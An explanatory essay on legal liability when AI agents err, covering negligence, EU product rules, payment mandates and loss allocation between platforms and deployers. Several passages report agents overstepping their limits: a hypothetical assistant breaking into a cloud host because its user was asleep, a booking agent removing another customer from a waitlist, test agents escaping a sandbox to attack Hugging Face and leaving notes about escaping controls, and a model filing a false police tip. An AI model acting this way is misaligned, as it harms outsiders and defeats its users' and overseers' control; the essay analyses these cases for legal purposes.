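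The EU's planned reforms don't clearly settle the matter either. Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough* reports that the provider will be liable when a fraudster starts or changes a payment, but an agent that misreads its instructions is not a fraudster. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that member states' ambassadors approved the reforms on 22 April 2026. But most of the rules will apply only 21 months after they enter into force, which means 2028 at the earliest, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

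### A $200 limit and a $900 chair

Suppose a user in the United States gives a shopping agent a debit card and writes, "Buy me a desk chair for up to $200." The agent buys one for $900.

The shop received an ordinary order and a working card, and knew nothing about the limit. Under UETA, the user can't escape the contract just because no person reviewed the purchase. The user could argue that the agent had no actual authority to spend $900, but the shop would reply that by handing over the card, the user appeared to allow its use. The shop would probably win, especially if the user kept the chair after discovering the price, because that looks like ratification.

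The bank probably owes the user nothing, not even the $700 above the limit, because the commentary makes the consumer liable for the whole transfer when someone with access exceeds their authority. If the user tells the bank that evening that the agent may no longer make payments, and the agent buys a second chair the next day, the exception no longer applies and the user has a much better claim.

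In the UK or the EU, the user could argue that they consented only to spending up to the equivalent of $200, so the entire $900 payment was unauthorised and the payment provider should refund it. The provider could answer that the user had consented in the agreed form by letting the agent use the card. Ashurst describes liability here as unclear. Wherever they live, the user may also have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, subject to that company's terms.

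Much of the difficulty arises because the limit was visible only to the user and the agent. Payment companies are trying to fix this with signed mandates, which are digital records of what a user has allowed. Google announced one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that all four global card schemes have launched their own frameworks for agent payments.

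In Google's original design, a user who is present signs the exact basket and price. A user who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent can complete a purchase that meets them. The cryptographic signature makes later changes detectable. The card network and the bank also receive a record showing that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

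A signed $200 mandate would have allowed the shop or the card network to reject the $900 order before any money moved. If the shop had seen the mandate and accepted the order anyway, it would struggle to argue that the agent appeared to have authority to place it. The user's position against a US bank is less certain. A mandate sent to the bank might count as notice that larger payments were not authorised, but the commentary refers to a consumer withdrawing a person's authority and does not mention a cap set in advance.

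A mandate also can't show that the user understood what they signed. If the user meant $200 but signed for $2,000, the signature would be valid and the evidence would favour the shop. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible or whether anyone validly granted the authority. Even so, a signed record is much better evidence than a chat history. Osborne Clarke warns that agent payments will be hard to defend in disputes without explicit rules and evidence of what the user delegated.

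### Why sign-off has to come before the message or payment

A person's approval is most useful before an agent sends a message or payment that could commit the business. A reviewer can restore a wrongly deleted file if there is a backup, but by the time a reviewer finds a wrongly promised refund, the customer may already have bought a ticket because of it. A correct policy elsewhere on its website did not protect Air Canada from liability, and an internal discount limit may not protect a business whose customers never saw it.

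A business can't have a person read every chatbot reply, but it can distinguish an answer about opening hours from one that states a price, grants a refund or accepts someone else's terms. It can also enforce its limits outside the agent, for example by giving the agent a card that the issuer will decline above a set amount.

Reviewing an agent's deals afterward can still work if the other side has agreed to let the company reverse them. IMDA's group gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods throughout the week but whose staff check the purchases only weekly. The company could negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within a week. Without that right, it may already be bound to pay for a purchase by the time staff check it.

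## Who must compensate a third party harmed by an agent

A business can agree with its customers and suppliers on who pays for an agent's mistakes, but it has no such agreement with a stranger whose files the agent exposes. Under the rule of privity, only the parties to a contract can normally enforce it or be bound by it. The stranger therefore usually has to rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, and most often on negligence.

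IMDA's legal working group tested how negligence law would apply to an invented case. Company Y sells a personal assistant that operates a computer by clicking and typing. The terms of use allow everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings, forbid illegal activities, and warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for what it does. Alice, a customer, stores a document containing her name, phone number and card details with a cloud host, Z, and lets the agent read it. Each time she gives the agent a new task, she tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

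Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z is down for maintenance then, so the agent cannot open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get the data, although Z has industry-standard security. The break-in prolongs Z's outage, costs Z money, and makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers lose money to identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it classed the break-in as high-impact and would normally have asked first, but went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

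Z and the people whose documents leaked want compensation. Their negligence claims would depend on duty, breach, causation and whether the loss was too remote.

### Duty: who had to take care of strangers

In Singapore, a duty of care depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the two sides were closely enough connected (proximity), and whether any policy reason counts against a duty. The working group generally agreed that carelessness by anyone in the chain could foreseeably harm Z and the others. It was less sure about proximity, because Company Y may never have heard of Z, and a duty to everyone whose computer its agent might reach would be a duty to practically the whole world.

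Some members answered that control can create proximity, because a company that decides where and how an agent can act should have the likely victims in mind. Companies also intend these products for use at scale, and people already expect the companies to patch security flaws. This argument is fairly strong against Y, which chose to sell an agent that could visit any website, so website owners were an obvious group to consider. It is weaker for the people whose documents leaked, since their only link to Y is that they happened to use the same host as one of its customers.

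Compensation also depends on the kind of loss. In negligence claims, courts in England and many US states are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, such as profits lost during an outage that damaged no property. Singapore's courts apply the same test for a duty of care to every kind of loss, which makes Z's claim somewhat easier there.

Y's disclaimer might also count against a duty or narrow it, but only Alice accepted the disclaimer. It would be odd if her clicking past it reduced what Y owed to people who never saw it.

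### Breach: what each party could reasonably have done

To judge whether anyone had fallen short of reasonable care, the working group began with what each party controlled.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could reasonably have done | What makes its fault debatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, the model's guardrails | Train the model to follow instructions and to refuse illegal or harmful acts; disclose known gaps, such as how often it fails to ask first | It cannot anticipate every use of a general-purpose model |
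| Tool provider | The software that turned the model's choices into clicks and typing | Perhaps block websites already known to be harmful | The tool worked correctly, and no unauthorised person used it |
| Company Y | The agent's standing instructions, tools, sequence of tasks and approval features | Test whether the agent obeys instructions and avoids illegal shortcuts; add safeguards if it does not; give users a way to oversee it; disclose the remaining risks | It did warn that the agent might act unexpectedly |
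| Alice | Her request, the limits she set, any monitoring | Tell the agent to ask first, as she did; watch it work | Constant watching defeats the purpose of an assistant |
| Cloud host Z | Its own security | Keep to industry standards, as it did; perhaps keep agents out | Few hosts yet plan for agents in particular |
| Owners of the leaked documents | Where they stored their documents | Nothing more | They are only claimants |

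Alice looks the least blameworthy of the possible defendants. The group proposed judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user" because Y marketed the agent to the general public. With every task, she repeated her instruction that the agent ask first. If the law also required her to watch the screen at midnight, few people could use such an agent without being negligent.

Y is more exposed to liability. Alice's rule was only an instruction that the model could fail to follow, and Y was the party that could have enforced it in software by holding certain actions until Alice replied. Y's lawyers would point out that such a check is harder to build for an agent that works through a screen than for one that sends database commands, because an intrusion and an ordinary login can both consist of typing and clicking. If Y tried to blame Alice, her lawyers would reply that Y chose to sell an agent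 whose actions it could not reliably tell apart.

The group also thought a warning could be one way of taking reasonable care, but found it hard to say what a warning for a general-purpose agent should contain. "This agent may act unexpectedly" is true but barely helps a user avoid a break-in. If such a warning were enough, every company in the chain could write one and leave the whole risk with the user. Statutes in Singapore and some other countries limit disclaimers in certain cases.

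If Z's security had been poor, a court could have reduced Z's compensation for contributory negligence, because Z was partly to blame for its own loss, and the owners of the leaked documents could have sued Z.

### Causation: whether the missing safeguard would have helped

Claimants must show that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. This test separates the possible failures more sharply than the question of breach does. If Y had built a reliable check that held high-impact actions for approval, the agent would have waited for Alice to wake up. She might have missed the class, but Z's servers would have been safe. It is harder to judge whether more testing by Y would have prevented the harm, because the tests might not have included an unavailable document and a midnight deadline. A better-worded instruction from Alice would probably have made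 no difference, since the agent seems to have understood her instruction and disregarded it.

That last point relies on the agent's written reasoning. Because the agent wrote it before acting, it is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's later "confession", but it may also be wrong about what led to the action.

Members disagreed about how serious the problem of proof is. Some thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what went wrong inside a trained model. Reading the code is not enough, because the model's behaviour also depends on the amount and quality of its training data, and nobody can say exactly how much data would have been sufficient. Developers may also refuse to hand over their code. Others replied that courts routinely deal with technical evidence and shared blame, and that the common law could adapt case by case.

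A claimant may not need to explain the model's inner workings, though the pessimists are right about those. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the event alone. Z could similarly argue that a booking assistant does not normally break into a server if its supplier has taken proper care. This inference is weaker than the one about the car, because courts have long experience with careful driving and little with careful agent design. Even if Z proves that several companies contributed, a court still has to divide the loss among them.

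### Remoteness: how much had to be foreseeable

A defendant pays only for types of harm that were reasonably foreseeable at the time of the breach. The law does not usually require the defendant to have foreseen how the harm would happen. IMDA's group gave the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company that deployed it might not have foreseen theft, but it could certainly have foreseen that a trading agent would cause financial loss, so it might still be liable.

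The outcome can therefore depend on how broadly a court describes the harm. If the type of harm in Alice's case is "financial loss to someone the agent deals with", it was foreseeable. If it is "loss from a break-in at a cloud host", Y could argue that a criminal intrusion was an abnormal and disproportionate step for an assistant that books restaurants. Members of the group accepted that the type of harm can be hard to distinguish from the way it happened.

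Some members went further and argued that, because everyone in the industry knows agents behave unpredictably, a company that sells one has foreseen that it will do something unexpected and has accepted the risk. They added that the company also chose how much autonomy to give the agent. Others objected that foreseeability no longer limits liability unless the court names a definite type of harm. The objection is sound in legal principle, but recent events have made it less important for intrusions into other people's systems. The group published its paper in May 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and an Australian's AI assistant did something close to what Alice's had done. A company that releases a general-purpose agent now would struggle to argue that an intrusion was unforeseeable.

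### The Australian fitness class

On 10 August 2026 Australia's ABC News reported on a man it called Andrew, who worked for an Australian AI company. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) retells the story. Andrew had asked OpenClaw, a personal assistant running on Anthropic's Claude, to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. According to ACS, Australia's professional association for the technology sector, Andrew then asked whether the agent could also move him up the waiting list, and the agent removed a customer who was ahead of him.

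Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the booking system did not stop one user from cancelling another's place. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) added the next day that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. A later Axios article says the agent removed the other person from the class itself, but the earlier accounts agree that it removed them from the waiting list.

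The incident is similar enough to the Singapore case to show that the working group's example was not far-fetched, but the legal positions differ. Alice was asleep and had told her agent to ask first, while Andrew was awake and had asked for something he could get on a waiting list only at someone else's expense. He could have meant only "is there a proper way to do this?", but a court would probably examine his request more critically than Alice's. The gym, or whoever supplied its software, also seems more at fault than Z, because any customer who found the flaw could have misused it.

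The customer who lost their place on the waiting list would have trouble recovering damages for negligence, even from a plainly careless defendant. Losing the place is not an injury or property damage, and the place has almost no financial value. The gym might claim the cost of investigating and correcting the bookings, but the defendant could argue that the gym should have fixed the flaw.

ASD advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person review their actions, particularly where other users or outside services might be involved. It also told organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit flaws quickly. A claimant could cite this advice as evidence of what a careful user or host should have known from August onwards.

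### The case for paying without fault

IMDA's group recognised that the break-in might have happened even if everyone in Alice's case had taken reasonable care. Under negligence law, Z and the others would then bear their own losses. The group considered strict liability as an alternative but did not agree on it.

One existing strict liability rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. A landowner who brings something unusual and dangerous onto the land must pay for the harm if it escapes, even if the landowner was not careless. Some members saw a useful analogy with an agent that acts outside its instructions. Others resisted calling agents dangerous, since most do only low-risk tasks such as arranging calendars.

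Members who favoured a new strict liability rule wanted victims to be able to claim without arguing over which company had failed. One version would let a victim claim against any of a defined group, such as the model developer, the system builder and the deployer, who would then divide the cost among themselves. Alternatively, the law could name one company to pay first and recover the money from the others later. Opponents feared open-ended liability, because harm from an agent's mistakes can spread in ways that harm from a faulty appliance cannot. They also worried that users would become careless, and that companies would be treated the same whether or not they had tested thoroughly. Supporters replied that even a careful company knew it was releasing something unpredictable.

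The group discussed compromises, including a cap on damages, strict liability only for high-risk uses or consumer sales, and a limit on how many steps removed from the agent a victim could be. It recommended further study and did not choose among them. Singapore's product liability laws cover narrow categories, such as consumer goods that fail to meet safety standards, but not losses from AI.

### What American law adds

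In the United States, too, a victim will usually have to prove fault. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that judges who consider AI useful to society probably won't hold its makers strictly liable under existing law. Claimants would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while the industry's standards are still forming. Calo adds that negligence claims can still push companies to improve their controls, as they have in computer security.

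California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It rules out the kind of argument Air Canada made when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Because the law covers those who use AI as well as those who make it, it would apply to Alice, a deployer and Company Y alike.

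The law creates no new right to compensation, so a claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants keep their other defences, and may offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In a Californian version of Alice's case, Y could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a booking assistant breaking into a server, which relies on much the same facts. How much the law helps victims will depend on how readily courts accept that second argument, which the incidents of 2026 make less persuasive.

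A victim may also be able to seek compensation from the company that supplied the software to the deployer. *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in a federal court in California, offers one possible route. Derek Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and had been rejected every time. He alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not the employer.

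In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case to continue. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had alleged that employers delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday: deciding which applicants to reject. Under this theory the agent is Workday itself, not its software. The judge contrasted this alleged role with that of a supplier whose software only applies an employer's own criteria. In May 2025 she provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated.

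The theory lets a victim sue a second defendant without proving which company caused the error. It applies most naturally to AI agents, because a platform whose agent makes decisions for its customers looks more like a delegate than one that sells a spreadsheet. But the theory comes from statutes that expressly mention agents, and the ordinary law of negligence has no similar definition, so PocketOS's customers could not use it to claim for a deleted database. IMDA's group listed the case as raising the open question of whether suppliers of AI agents must themselves comply with laws concerned with outcomes, such as those on discrimination.

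### Where the claims against OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The most serious known intrusions by agents in 2026 happened while developers were testing their own models. In each case, the same company was the model developer, the platform and the deployer, and the victim was an outsider.

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only when Hugging Face told it.

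According to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had breached consumer protection law. On 4 August, Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported that 15 attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records, including notes the agent had left itself about escaping its controls. The Pennsylvania Attorney General, in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, accuses the company of failing to test and deploy its technology responsibly. By the end of September, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for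 autonomous AI remained an open legal question.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed safeguards for testing, and used an environment with exploitable flaws. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out, and that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations are unproven, but if a court accepts them, they would help anyone bringing a negligence claim, since they describe a known danger and precautions that OpenAI could have taken.

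Bonta, however, sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance (interference with the safety or rights of the public at large), not for negligence. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants an order stopping the practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost through them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The main aim is to change the company's conduct. A win for the state would not necessarily compensate Hugging Face for the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, which is the loss that corresponds to Z's.

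OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company points out that it has published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The fact that other laboratories have the same problem may suggest that OpenAI was no more careless than they were, but it also suggests that the danger was well known. Boone notes that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI, but those cases concern ChatGPT's conversations with users, not agents' actions.

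Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that three Claude models gained unauthorised access to those systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three breaches, the earliest in April, according to *Anthropic AI Breaches 3 Firms in Cyber Test* (ANI, 2026). The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm running the tests with it, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. They used basic methods that exploited weaknesses such as poor passwords. Anthropic told the affected organisations and suspended its cybersecurity tests.

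The company described these events as operational failures, not failures of the model's alignment (how well its aims match what people intend). That description could help the claimant in a negligence case, because leaving a test system connected to the internet by mistake is an ordinary human error that a court can assess without understanding the model. The affected organisations could recover less because their passwords were weak.

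Anthropic later disclosed further incidents, mostly involving government websites. In one, Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*. Coverage of Anthropic's incidents describes disclosures but no lawsuits, although an organisation can settle a claim privately.

### The EU's new rules on defective software

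The European Union applies strict liability to defective products, and its revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software is a product. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. If a supplier updates an online agent every few weeks, the parties may dispute which version counts as new.

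The victim must still prove a defect and the damage it caused. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider the product's cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after release.

A victim can first sue the manufacturer, which for software includes the developer of an agent and any company that sells it under its own name. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration, so a model developer may have to pay for a fault in the model inside someone else's agent. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or authorised representative. Distributors and online marketplaces are liable in limited circumstances, for example when a distributor fails to identify its supplier within a month of being asked. Free and open-source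 software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

A deployer that only uses an agent it bought is not a manufacturer, so the victim would have to sue it under national law, usually for negligence. The deployer becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent and then makes it available to others. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them, and none of them can exclude that liability by contract. Y's disclaimer would therefore not defeat a claim under the directive.

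The directive also deals with the problem of proof that divided the Singapore group. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
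- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

If the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It may also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed that defence. After the disclosures of 2026, a supplier could hardly use this defence when the defect is agents' general tendency to take unauthorised shortcuts.

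Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that the owner uses exclusively for work, and any data used for work, even partly.

| Loss, assuming a defective agent caused it | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury, or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
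| Family photos deleted with no other copy | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| Family photos deleted but restored free from a backup | Probably nothing to compensate |
| A laptop used for both work and private life, physically ruined | Yes |
| Client files deleted from that same laptop | No, because the data is used for work |
| A company's production database | No, because a company cannot claim and the data is professional |
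| Private documents made public but not deleted or altered | No, because a leak is not destruction or corruption |
| Profits lost during an outage, without any other covered damage | No |

If PocketOS had been in the EU and the new rules had applied to its loss, it still could not have claimed compensation for its database under this directive. A self-employed person could not claim for a lost customer list either, because the list is professional data even though its owner is an individual. These businesses have to rely on their contracts and on national law.

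In the Singapore case, Z cannot claim because it is a company. The owners of the leaked documents can, but a leak is not covered damage, and money lost to identity theft counts only if it results from covered damage. They would have to rely on data protection law, which has its own right to compensation, or on negligence. The Australian who lost a place on the waiting list would also get no compensation under the strict liability rules. Europe's strict liability therefore excludes most of the harms that tool-using agents have been reported to cause. It will matter more when agents control machines, manage medication or look after people's personal files.

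The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive could have helped some of these victims.

### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties in advance, which regulators enforce with fines, but it does not give victims compensation. A claimant can use a breach of these duties as evidence, and under the Product Liability Directive a court may presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement.

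The Act places most duties on providers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. As IMDA notes, someone who uses an agent purely for personal purposes is not a deployer, so Alice would have no duties under the Act. A business that builds an agent for its own staff is usually both provider and deployer.

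How much either has to do depends mainly on whether the system is high-risk. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or judge people's creditworthiness. An agent that writes code or tidies a database is not normally high-risk, however much damage it could do with a deletion command. The Act classifies systems largely by their purpose and the danger to people's health, safety and rights, and a rental company's bookings do not fit easily under any of those.

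The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, document how it works, make it record events automatically, and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must check that the system complies before putting it on the market. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and monitor the system in use. The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and must suspend use and inform the provider if it finds a serious risk.

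A deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last is the easiest to do by accident. If a firm buys a general office agent to sort email and a manager later has it rank job applicants, the firm may become the provider of a high-risk system and have to assess and document it, even though the firm neither built nor changed the software. The original supplier must generally cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

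The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Rules on telling people that they are dealing with an AI followed on 2 August 2026 and affect any business whose agent talks to customers. The high-risk duties were due on the same date, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until December 2027, a rejected job applicant in the EU cannot claim a breach of those duties and has to rely on discrimination, data protection and national liability law.

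## How to divide the loss fairly between platform and deployer

Current law often leaves open how a platform and a deployer should share a loss that both helped cause. A judge, a legislator or a lawyer drafting a contract needs a reason to put the loss on one company instead of the other. The four common reasons are that one company could have prevented the loss more cheaply, knew more about the danger, profits from the activity, or is better able to pay or insure.

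### Four grounds for placing a loss

The practical argument for charging the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply is that a company that expects to pay has a reason to act, so fewer losses happen. The platform can usually prevent a loss more cheaply when one software feature, such as a delay before deletions become final, can protect every customer. The deployer can usually do so more cheaply when the safeguard, such as a backup kept elsewhere, depends on its own systems.

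Knowledge matters because a company can only guard against dangers it can recognise. A platform can see how its agent fails across thousands of customers, while a deployer knows what its data is worth and who would suffer if it were lost.

Some argue that whoever profits from a risky activity should also pay for the harm it causes. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) quotes the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, on making the manufacturer pay because it "created the risk and reaped the profit". But a deployer profits too, by spending less on wages or serving customers faster. Some benefits go to neither company, as when a safer self-driving car protects other road users.

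A company with many customers or a good insurer can spread a loss that would ruin a smaller company, but that ability doesn't show who was at fault. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) argues that insurance settles who pays but not who is responsible, and that it can make companies careless unless their liability depends on their safeguards.

These grounds can conflict. Suppose a three-person start-up sells a payments agent to a large bank, and the agent pays one supplier twice. The start-up could have added a check for duplicate payments with an afternoon's work, and it knew from other customers that the agent sometimes repeats payments. The bank earns far more from the agent and could easily absorb the loss. Prevention and knowledge are reasons for the start-up to bear the loss, while profit and ability to pay are reasons for the bank to bear it.

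Free software makes the conflict sharper. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model and runs it in the cloud, and the agent harms another company. The model's developer may be the only party that could have changed how it behaves, yet the developer may have earned nothing from this use and be unable to pay.

A platform and a deployer should divide a loss mainly according to which of them was better able to prevent it, because this can reduce the number of losses, whereas dividing losses according to who profits mostly just determines who bears them. Ability to pay matters more when the victim is a third party, since a court judgment against an insolvent company is worth little.

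### The Hand test and a safeguard worth building once

The Hand test, named after the American judge Learned Hand, bases the standard of care on the idea of cheap prevention. It requires a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. The expected loss is the chance of the loss multiplied by its size, so a 1% chance of losing $10,000 is an expected loss of $100. Under this test, a company is careless if it skips a $60 safeguard that would prevent that whole loss, but not if the safeguard costs $200.

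In this invented example, a platform has 10,000 deployers, and each faces a 0.2% chance per year that the agent will cause a $500,000 loss. The expected annual loss is $1,000 per deployer, or $10 million in total from about 20 incidents. A safeguard costs $3,000 a year per deployer if each builds and runs its own, but only $100 if the platform builds it once for everyone. The platform's version prevents 80% of the loss.

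| | Each deployer builds its own | The platform builds it once |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost per deployer | $3,000 | $100 |
| Expected loss prevented per deployer | At most $1,000 | $800 |
| Yearly cost for all 10,000 | $30 million | $1 million |
| Expected loss prevented for all 10,000 | At most $10 million | $8 million |
| Does the test require it? | No | Yes |

The platform is careless if it doesn't spend $1 million on the safeguard to prevent $8 million of harm, but no deployer is careless for leaving the safeguard out, even though each could have built it.

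The same safeguard may be worth building for one deployer but not another. A deployer with $2 million at stake and the same 0.2% risk has an expected loss of $4,000, so a $3,000 safeguard is worth building if it prevents more than three-quarters of that loss. But if the platform has already installed its own version, the remaining expected loss is $800, and the deployer's safeguard is again not worth building. Reasonable care by one company therefore depends on what the other has done.

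We rarely have such numbers in real cases, and we can't get the probability from incident reports. An average also hides the difference between paying $1,000 every year and losing $500,000 at once, which could close a small firm. The calculation must also include everyone's losses, because a platform that counts only the claims it expects to pay will build too few safeguards.

Herbosch treats the test as an upper limit on what deployers must do and worries that this could weaken their responsibility. If checking an agent's work costs more than the harm it would prevent, a deployer can skip the checks without being negligent, even though the harm still happens.

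### When only the deployer knows which database is live

The result can reverse if the safeguard depends on a fact only the deployer knows. Suppose the platform's safeguard holds any deletion from a live database until a person approves it. The deployer has two databases, "main" and "main2", and the platform can't tell which one customers are using.

The platform could guess, but if guessing prevents only 5% of the expected loss, it fails the Hand test because it saves $50 per deployer and costs $100. The platform could instead hold every deletion for approval. If the agent makes 1,000 harmless deletions a year from test databases, and each approval takes a dollar's worth of someone's time, this adds $1,000 in costs to save $800, so it fails the test too.

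The deployer could mark the live database in its settings for perhaps $20 of an employee's time. The platform's safeguard would then again prevent 80% of the loss, so the two would together spend $120 to save $800. If the platform has built the safeguard and the deployer never marks the database, the deployer should bear the loss.

This holds only if the platform provided a place for the mark and explained what the mark was for. A platform can often get the missing fact by asking one question during set-up, so "we didn't know which database was live" is a weak excuse if it never asked.

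Some safeguards work even when the platform doesn't know whether a database is live or a test. A 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes final, like the one Railway extended to its API after the PocketOS incident, protects both. If such a delay would have undone a loss, the platform is still the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

### Making the deployer pay

The simplest rule is that the deployer always pays. The deployer chose the agent, connected it to its systems, and can stop using it. An injured customer knows whom to sue and doesn't have to investigate another company's model. The deployer also decides how much work to give the agent, so bearing every loss gives it a reason to keep the agent away from jobs where the risk outweighs the gain.

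Herbosch, who analyses liability by the incentives it creates, supports part of this argument for cases where the deployer suffers the loss. A business that chooses to rely on a poor agent can still avoid harm by checking the agent's work or keeping it away from important decisions. If buyers had complete information, they would also choose the agents that suited them best, which would push suppliers to improve.

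However, the rule works badly in the worked example. Each deployer expects to lose $1,000 a year, and the only safeguard it can build costs $3,000, so it builds nothing and pays for the losses. A defender of the rule could reply that the platform can now sell deployers a safeguard. This would cost the platform $100 per deployer, and each deployer should be willing to pay up to $800 for it.

That reply depends on deployers knowing what they are buying. Herbosch doubts they can know enough, because a developer that can't fully predict its agent's behaviour can't fully inform its customers. Few customers could test an advertised safeguard, like the guardrails PocketOS relied on, before using the product. The rule is fairer for dangers the deployer can see and control, such as an access token with overly broad permissions.

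### Making the platform pay

The platform can build a safeguard once, learn from failures at many customers, and spread the cost of the remaining losses. If it had to pay for every loss in the worked example, it would spend $1 million on the safeguard and about $2 million on the four incidents each year that the safeguard didn't prevent. It could recover this by charging each deployer $300, much less than the $1,000 expected loss each faced before.

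Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, told Axios that the companies developing the most advanced models are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. She added that those hosting and deploying the models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

That qualification matters because deployers differ in risk. Suppose that, before anyone adds a safeguard, 9,000 careful deployers each have a 0.1% chance of the $500,000 loss and 1,000 careless ones each have a 1.1% chance. The average is still 0.2%, so a platform that covers every loss and charges all deployers the same must collect $1,000 from each. Careful deployers then pay twice their $500 expected loss, while careless ones pay less than a fifth of their $5,500 expected loss. Since the charge is uniform, no deployer saves money by restricting what the agent can do.

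The platform could charge risky deployers more, but it often can't see the risk. For example, it may not know that a customer's unrelated file contains an access token with broad permissions until the agent uses it. Reducing what the platform pays when the deployer was careless is more practical, because no one has to examine the deployer's set-up until a loss occurs.

### Sharing the loss according to fault

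Under shared fault, a court assigns each company a percentage of the fault. If the platform is 70% at fault for a $500,000 loss and the deployer 30%, the platform bears $350,000 and the deployer $150,000. Both have a reason to be careful, since neither can skip a cheap safeguard and leave the other to pay for the whole loss. The approach also suits American law if Calo is right that courts will require proof of negligence.

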